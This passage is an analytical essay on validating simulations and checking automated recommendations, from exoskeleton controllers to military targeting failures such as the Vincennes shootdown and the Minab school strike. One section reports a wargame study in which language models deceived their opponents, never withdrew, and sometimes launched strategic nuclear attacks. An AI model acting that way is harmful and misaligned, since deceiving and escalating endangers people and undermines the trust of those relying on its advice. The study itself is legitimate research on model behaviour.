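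Luo and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a controller developed in simulation, without experiments on people, worked on a real hip exoskeleton. It reduced the energy people used by 24.3 per cent when walking, 13.1 per cent when running and 15.4 per cent when climbing stairs. These figures are persuasive because they were measured on people wearing the device. The same savings in a virtual body would have shown only that the controller worked in the simulation.

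A virtual wearer may also lack the habits that make real wearers hard to assist. In Wu and Stirling's experiment, people braced on every step after their boots failed to push on a few. Unless the simulation includes that reaction, a controller that occasionally misses a push will perform better in training than on a person.

### When virtual reality gave a different answer from the device

In *A Multi-Layer Sim-to-Real Framework for Gaze-Driven Assistive Neck Exoskeletons*, Rubow, Brewer and colleagues (2026) compared results from simulation, virtual reality and a physical powered neck exoskeleton. The device is meant for people whose neck muscles are too weak to hold up the head, and the wearer steers it by looking. The study started with seven new controllers and an existing one, which turns the head up, down, left or right at a constant speed when the eyes move away from the centre of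 view.

The researchers trained the new controllers on eye and head recordings from 18 people and tested them on recordings from seven others. At first, the controllers only had to predict the next small head movement. Two versions of a network with memory did this about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.00033 and 0.00038. When each then steered a virtual head for 90 seconds, the first version's error rose to 0.25 and the second's to 1.61.

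The networks diverged because each prediction in the first test began from a recorded head position. When a controller steers, its mistake changes where the head points, and the next prediction starts from that position. A tiny error at each step can then grow or die away, and accuracy on recorded data could not show which would happen.

The researchers rejected four controllers at this stage. Thirty healthy people tried the other four in virtual reality, where the scene moved according to their gaze while their heads stayed still. Twelve of them later wore the exoskeleton and used the three controllers that had passed the virtual-reality test to search a wall for coloured symbols.

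| Controller | Error in simulation | Preference in virtual reality | People who preferred it on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 0.25 | fourth | not tested |
| Formula fitted to the recordings | 0.28 | first | 3 |
| Network without memory | 0.37 | second | 4 |
| Simple rule | 1.19 | third | 5 |

The controller with the smallest error in simulation was the one people liked least in virtual reality. Rubow and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which its errors did not affect its later inputs. But the simulation did feed those errors back, and the controller still had the smallest error, so there was probably another cause. In the simulation, people looked at the same points however the head moved, whereas a real person reacts when the view starts to drift.

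On the device, the three remaining controllers ranked in the reverse of their virtual reality order. A split of five, four and three among 12 people could easily be chance, so the study does not show that the simple rule is best. Virtual reality was also a poor guide to what each person would like. Only three of the 12 had the same overall favourite in both settings, compared with about four expected if people chose at random. Six of the 12 matched when the researchers counted only the virtual tasks that involved searching, which most resembled the real task.

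The difference makes sense, because nothing pushed on anyone's head in virtual reality. The simple rule moved the virtual scene in a zigzag, which may have been jarring. On the device, the mechanism probably damped the motion, and one wearer called it smooth. Some found that the fitted formula moved too fast and kept drifting when they looked steadily at a target. Seven of the 12 preferred a controller other than the one they found the most symbols with, so comfort and a feeling of safety seem to have mattered more than the score.

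Virtual reality was still useful because it let the researchers reject an unpopular controller before anyone had to wear an exoskeleton that used it. But everyone who tried the exoskeleton was healthy and aged between 25 and 35. Patients who cannot resist a wrong movement may judge the controllers differently again, so the researchers would have to repeat the last test with them.

### Language models in simulated wars

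Military planners have long used wargames to explore how a conflict might develop. Language models can now play the leaders on every side, which makes it easy to run many games. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne that put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash into a simulated nuclear crisis. The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents believed. None of them chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, and some games included a strategic nuclear attack. In an earlier wargame at Stanford, all five language models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

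"None ever" is stronger evidence when it covers more games. If 20 independent games passed without a withdrawal, the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

The larger difficulty is validating the simulations. In Payne's games, credible threats on both sides sped up escalation, although deterrence theory holds that they should restrain it. The theory may be wrong, or language models may not behave like frightened heads of government. The games cannot settle this, and there have been no nuclear wars to check them against. Küsters and Conradie accept that it is debatable how far such results apply outside the simulation.

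The results are more useful as evidence about the models themselves. If a headquarters plans to ask a language model for advice in a crisis, the model's tendency not to back down matters whether or not a president would act the same way. Using the same games to predict what an enemy will do requires evidence that the enemy behaves like the model.

### A 92 per cent chance of success

Suppose planning software ranks ten plans and gives the best one a 92 per cent chance of success. The figure may mean that the plan succeeded in 920 of 1,000 simulated runs. The margin of error would then be less than two percentage points by the usual statistical formula, but this margin covers only random variation between runs. If the program assumes that the enemy has ten launchers and the real number is 30, a million runs would shrink the margin without correcting that error. The figure also depends on what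 the software counts as success, as Maoz's example of the factory and the hospital showed.

Choosing the top plan introduces another error. Suppose all ten plans have an 80 per cent chance of success, and the software's estimates are typically off by eight percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 92 per cent. Even if the software has no bias on any single plan, the top plan will usually look better than it is, because a plan is more likely to rank first when the software overestimates its chance.

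A record of past forecasts could expose both problems. If the software is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 plans to which it gave a 92 per cent chance will have succeeded. A short record is not enough, because software whose top-ranked plans succeed 80 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of at least nine successes in the first ten. After 100 plans, the difference between 80 and 92 successes would be easy to see.

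Few armed forces will carry out 100 comparable plans in one war. They could build a record faster by having the software forecast smaller events, such as whether a convoy will arrive on time or a bridge will still be standing the next day. Poor forecasts of these events would be a strong warning against relying on the software to forecast battles, though good ones would not prove that it can. Someone has to save each forecast before the event, including forecasts for plans that commanders changed or abandoned.

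### Checks open to an operator

An operator who cannot inspect a simulation can still change its assumptions. Suppose plan A has a 92 per cent chance of success if a bridge is intact and 35 per cent if it is not, while plan B has 75 and 70 per cent. If q is the chance that the bridge is down, the plans are equally good when

92 − 57q = 75 − 5q

which gives q = 0.33. Plan B is the better choice if there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the bridge is down. The commander now knows that a drone flight over the bridge is worth more than another thousand runs of the simulation.

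A planning staff can also test the software on a past operation by giving it the information that was available beforehand and comparing its forecast with what happened. The software must not have learned from that operation, which is hard to guarantee with a language model that may have been trained on histories of it. Mechanics can test a diagnostic system by creating a harmless fault, such as unplugging a spare sensor on the ground, and seeing whether the system reports it.

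A second model can help if it works differently from the first. When two simulations give different results, at least one is wrong, and the staff can look for the assumption that caused the difference. Matching results are weaker evidence, because both simulations may have started from the same mistake. If both take the number of enemy launchers from one intelligence report, their results can match even if the report is badly wrong.

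The operator therefore needs to trace each assessment back to the observation behind it. The squadrons' own maintenance records were a useful check on ALIS when a mechanic had written down what he or she saw on the aircraft, but not when someone had copied the entry from ALIS. When one screen showed a panel as fitted and another showed it as removed, mechanics had to go and look at the aircraft.

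## What can be checked in the time available

A mechanic who doubts a maintenance record can usually inspect the aircraft. The crew of a warship may have only a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and a missile crew may have only one minute. Some checks are quick enough to make even in that time. Mistakes in 1988, 2003 and 2026 show which checks people could have made under pressure and what stopped them from doing so.

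### The airliner's altitude

On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but it was an Airbus climbing along a civil air route.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry compared the crew's accounts with data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed that the aircraft had climbed continuously and sent a transponder code of a type that airliners use. But crew members had called out falling altitudes, and one operator had reported a military code. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to read signals from Bandar Abbas airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

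Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified the airliner goes further than the inquiry's findings. Aegis measured height and speed and displayed transponder codes, but the crew decided what the aircraft was, and they had marked it as an assumed enemy early on. The code could not show that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft also use the type of code it was sending. The inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the crew seem to have misread or misreported correct measurements when they expected an attack. The inquiry named stress and unconscious distortion of data as likely causes.

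Two altitude readings taken 15 seconds apart would have shown that the airliner was climbing. It reached about 13,500 feet in roughly seven and a half minutes, an average gain of 450 feet every 15 seconds. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first treating the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. But the large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he depended on what others called out.

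He could not have waited much longer for other evidence. When he fired, the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away and flying at about 380 knots. It would have been overhead in just over a minute and a half, and an attacker could have released a weapon sooner.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

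According to the British Ministry of Defence's published summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for this classification covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

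A second source might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the full air picture. The remaining option was to wait. According to the British summary, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, waiting could have killed the crew. The most useful checks could have been made in the days before, when someone could have narrowed the criteria and kept the battery from operating independently until its communications worked.

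The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board also found that the electronic identification system worked poorly and recommended giving operators more control.

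### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives their fullest account. The officials describe a series of smaller failures that began with an old database entry. The school stood on land that had belonged to the base, and American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by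 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a software tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years without correcting the database. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, after the play markings appeared. An analyst who looked at that imagery without the military label might have recognised a school.

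CNN reported in July that the targeting databases marked some records on Iran as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* notes that officials neither confirmed nor denied this. According to KEYT, two of CNN's sources said the commanders acted for "expediency".

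Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command had cut its own team from ten people to one and left it out of planning. These reviews were optional, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the building. Under American doctrine, commanders can also use target vetting, an optional step in which officials check the intelligence behind a target and look at any new imagery. It is unclear how thoroughly anyone vetted the school. A senator's letter of July 2026, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), refers to the school's place on lists of "verified targets".

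Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported a similar view. By September, officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding faults in the data and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

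These accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. If staff then assumed the record was sound because Maven didn't flag it, they made an error of omission. But if CNN is right about the warnings, at least some commanders knew the data were old, and trust in software would explain less. It remains unknown whether Maven displayed those warnings, whether a language model handled the record, and who approved this target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials wanted to delay publication. In late November the Pentagon had still given no cause, according to a Russian news summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

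United Nations investigators are firmer, saying that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They also say there are reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

The planners faced no incoming missile, unlike the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery, and the building had stood in the same place for years. The planners were short of time because the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Postponing every strike could have lost them the element of surprise, but they could have left one doubtful building off the first day's list.

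### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

The best-known claim about hurried approvals comes from an intelligence officer quoted in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. He said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, the Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, and had handled dozens a day. The check reportedly consisted mainly of confirming that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently.

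Kahn and colleagues doubt that operators had only seconds. They cite a 2024 report by Dwoskin but give no timings of their own. Both sides may be partly right, because the officer was describing one stage of the work, and other staff may have spent longer on locating the person or estimating the harm to civilians. A 20-second look is much less worrying if a lawyer's review comes next than if the bombing does. Timed records from the system could show how long each stage took, but neither side has published any.

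The time per target makes a large difference to staffing. For 1,000 recommendations in a day:

| Time on each | Total work | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 10 minutes by each of two reviewers | 333 hours | 42 |

If all 20 or so people in the 18th Airborne Corps's Maven cell spent an eight-hour shift only reviewing recommendations, they could give each of 1,000 recommendations about 9.6 minutes. But they also have to match weapons to targets, coordinate units and deal with changes, so they would need extra staff for the reviews, though the number would be small compared with the 2,000 people who did comparable work in 2003. Keeping up with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions in an hour would be much harder. At 10 minutes per review, it would take 167 people working at once.

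The first day's strikes on Iran averaged one every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel would each have much longer per case. With 21 reviewers in three shifts, seven would be on duty at any time, and each would receive a new case about every ten minutes. Central Command's system could keep up this pace beyond the first day. Lyngaas quotes Michael Kurilla, a former head of the command, as saying that the system could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

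Planners can also review fixed targets before a war begins. At ten minutes each, Central Command's former team of ten could have looked at 1,000 buildings in just over two working days, while one person would need 21 days. A full study of the civilians around a site takes longer. If each study took two hours, the team would need 25 working days, so they would have to choose which buildings to study.

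### Quick checks and slow questions

Several useful checks don't require any knowledge of how a model works:

| Check | What the operator looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age and source | The date of the newest image or report, and who made the entry | A new report that repeats an old one |
| Sensor health | Whether the sensor passed its latest test | Faults that the test does not cover |
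| Position | Whether the coordinates match the object, and where friendly troops and protected sites are | Errors in the map or the list of protected sites |
| Second source | Whether a different sensor or unit shows the same thing | A mistake that both sources share |
| Tested conditions | Whether testers tried this software version on such objects, terrain and weather | Changes that the operator cannot see |

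Most of these checks take seconds if the screen already shows the information, and much longer if someone has to call another headquarters for it. Checking a second source can be quick when it is nearby. The frigate USS *Sides* was also tracking the Iranian airliner, and its data matched the climb that the *Vincennes* had recorded.

Several sources can agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The intercepts had probably led the snipers and gunners to expect an enemy, so their reports were not fully independent. Checking the position of every friendly unit would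 have tested whether the target was friendly. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines decide to kill.

No quick check shows why a model reached its result. Engineers may need days to investigate a single output and may still not find a clear answer. An officer with two minutes to review a recommended target would usually do better to open the latest photograph of it, which could show that the building is a school, whatever the model's reasons for recommending it.

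Software can make some of the quick checks. A few lines of ordinary code can compare an image's date with today's. After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven new features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the features had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many errors they missed. Staff may again assume that no alert means no problem. A screen that always showed the age of the imagery, with or without an alert, would make this mistake less likely.

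Exoskeleton wearers have to make their checks before setting off. They can confirm that the sensors pass their tests, that the device is in the right mode, and that the load and terrain are within the range it was tested for.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The quick checks could be part of a simple procedure. A reviewer would first judge the evidence before seeing the software's recommendation. The amount of checking would then depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If a required check was missing, the commander would delay or refuse.

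Some experimental evidence supports judging first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an online experiment with 199 people, testing designs that made participants think for themselves before relying on an AI's advice, for instance by deciding first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with only showing an explanation, but participants disliked the most effective ones.

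In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore make people more stubborn without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The West Point cadets also answered first, but their experiment cannot show whether the order helped because no group saw the advice first.

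Reviewers should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to look again before keeping their first answer. For a building, one analyst could describe a recent image without knowing its label in the database, and someone would then look into any mismatch. At a minute each, 1,000 buildings would take about 17 hours, or a day for three people. That is little work for planned strikes, but the check is useless if the image is out of date or too blurred to show what the building is.

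A ship's captain has no time for written descriptions, but he could ask one sailor to read out an aircraft's altitude twice, without mentioning what the crew thinks the aircraft is.

### Matching the check to the harm

Under the threshold described earlier, a strike on a building in a town needs far more checking than a drone flight for another look, which the operator can also call off.

Sorting cases this way saves reviewers a lot of time. If they spent one minute on each of 1,000 recommendations and another 30 minutes on each of the riskiest 100, they would need about 67 hours, or nine people working eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on every recommendation would take 21 people, though the riskiest cases would get only about a third as much time.

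This works only if staff choose the right 100 for the slower check. If they had sorted by the label in the database, the school at Minab would have counted as a naval facility and might have received only the short check. It is safer to sort by how many people could die if the label were wrong. A building in a town, next to homes and a pharmacy, would then get the slower check even if it were labelled military.

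No experiment seems to have measured how many wrong strikes such sorting would prevent. American forces had moved in this direction, though. Human Rights Watch (2026) says they had improved their targeting in recent years by using multiple intelligence sources, teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirmation that the target was a lawful military objective. Minab is a warning about what can happen when a headquarters omits such a check, but one strike cannot show how much protection the check usually gives.

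### When to wait or refuse

Delay can also kill people. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, and w the chance that waiting would reveal the truth about a harmless one. Let k be the chance that, by waiting, the crew would fail to stop a hostile contact that they could have stopped by firing now. With the same costs as before for a false strike and a miss, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × w × C_false > p × k × C_miss

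If the contact is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, the two costs are equal, and w is 0.4, the left side is 0.2 times the cost. Early in an approach, k may be only 0.05, which makes the right side 0.025 times the cost, so the crew should wait. At the last moment when they can still stop an attack, k may be 0.9, which raises the right side to 0.45 times the cost, so they should fire. The crew can estimate that moment in advance from the contact's speed and the range of their own weapons, and they should use the time before it for checks.

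For an empty-looking building that can wait until tomorrow, k is close to zero, so even a small chance of finding an error would justify the delay. A mobile launcher preparing to fire is closer to the air defence case, and a commander might accept less evidence because the launcher could kill people within minutes.

A strict rule against firing without confirmation from a second source could leave a battery defenceless. The Patriot crew lacked the communications to get that confirmation, so under such a rule they could not have fired at anything. An enemy who learned the rule could jam the second source before attacking. Air defence crews therefore need a fallback agreed in advance, such as the preset limits described earlier. Because the fallback must also cover threats that look like aircraft, it will sometimes lead to mistakes.

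Refusal also becomes harder to enforce when too many cases fail the check. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. The military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, and the critical ones alone took over a year. If half of 1,000 targets carried an age warning and each took 30 minutes to clear, the work would take 250 hours, or about a day for 32 people. A commander without those people would be tempted to ignore all the warnings.

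The remedy is to check the data in peacetime and, if the checks are incomplete, to strike fewer targets at first. Commanders may still need to override a warning when lives are at risk. The software could require them to enter a name and a reason for each override, which takes only seconds. This would not stop a determined commander, but an officer might hesitate to record expediency as the reason for overriding a warning about a building whose latest image is seven years old.

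### Records for a later review

War on the Rocks cites the review of a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can ask people what they assumed, but for software they need records made at the time, because an update may have changed the model before the investigation starts.

A useful record would contain the data on the reviewer's screen, their dates, and the software version. It would also include the reviewer's first judgment, the machine's recommendation, any warning that someone overrode, and the time spent on each step. Investigators could then run the same version on the same data to see whether it gave the same result. This could separate a bad input from a bad output and show whether anyone had checked either, but it would not explain the model's reasons. An exoskeleton could keep a similar record of its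 sensor readings, mode and torque for investigators to use after a fall.

Software can keep most of this record automatically, so even a crew under attack would lose almost no time. The record must also include the recommendations officers rejected, so that investigators can see whether officers were rejecting the bad ones.

The Pentagon's systems for learning from civilian harm have weakened. A 2022 plan to reduce such harm contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had fully achieved none of the objectives by the end of September 2025. The Joint Staff disputed this, saying that one had been complete since December 2024.

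The plan included a shared database for civilian-harm reports and the lessons drawn from them. It was on track for first use in October 2025, but the Army stopped paying for it. The Army also stopped funding instructors for red teams, which independently challenge plans and help avoid mistaken targets. The plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was meeting its legal duties and reviewing its policy.

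The inspectors finished their work in September 2025, five months before the war, so the report cannot show that these cuts contributed to the Minab strike. The same office had already found in 2021, before the cuts, that Central Command's records on civilian casualties were too incomplete to show whether its subordinate commands had followed policy.

Reviewers also need information from outside the armed forces. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon referred Airwars to its own civilian protection centre, which had lost many of its staff.

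The abandoned database would have recorded what happened to civilians, but nothing in the inspector general's description suggests that it would have stored what an officer saw in Maven or how long the officer looked at it. Investigators could find out how people used the software before a strike only if the Pentagon preserved Maven's logs and gave them access.
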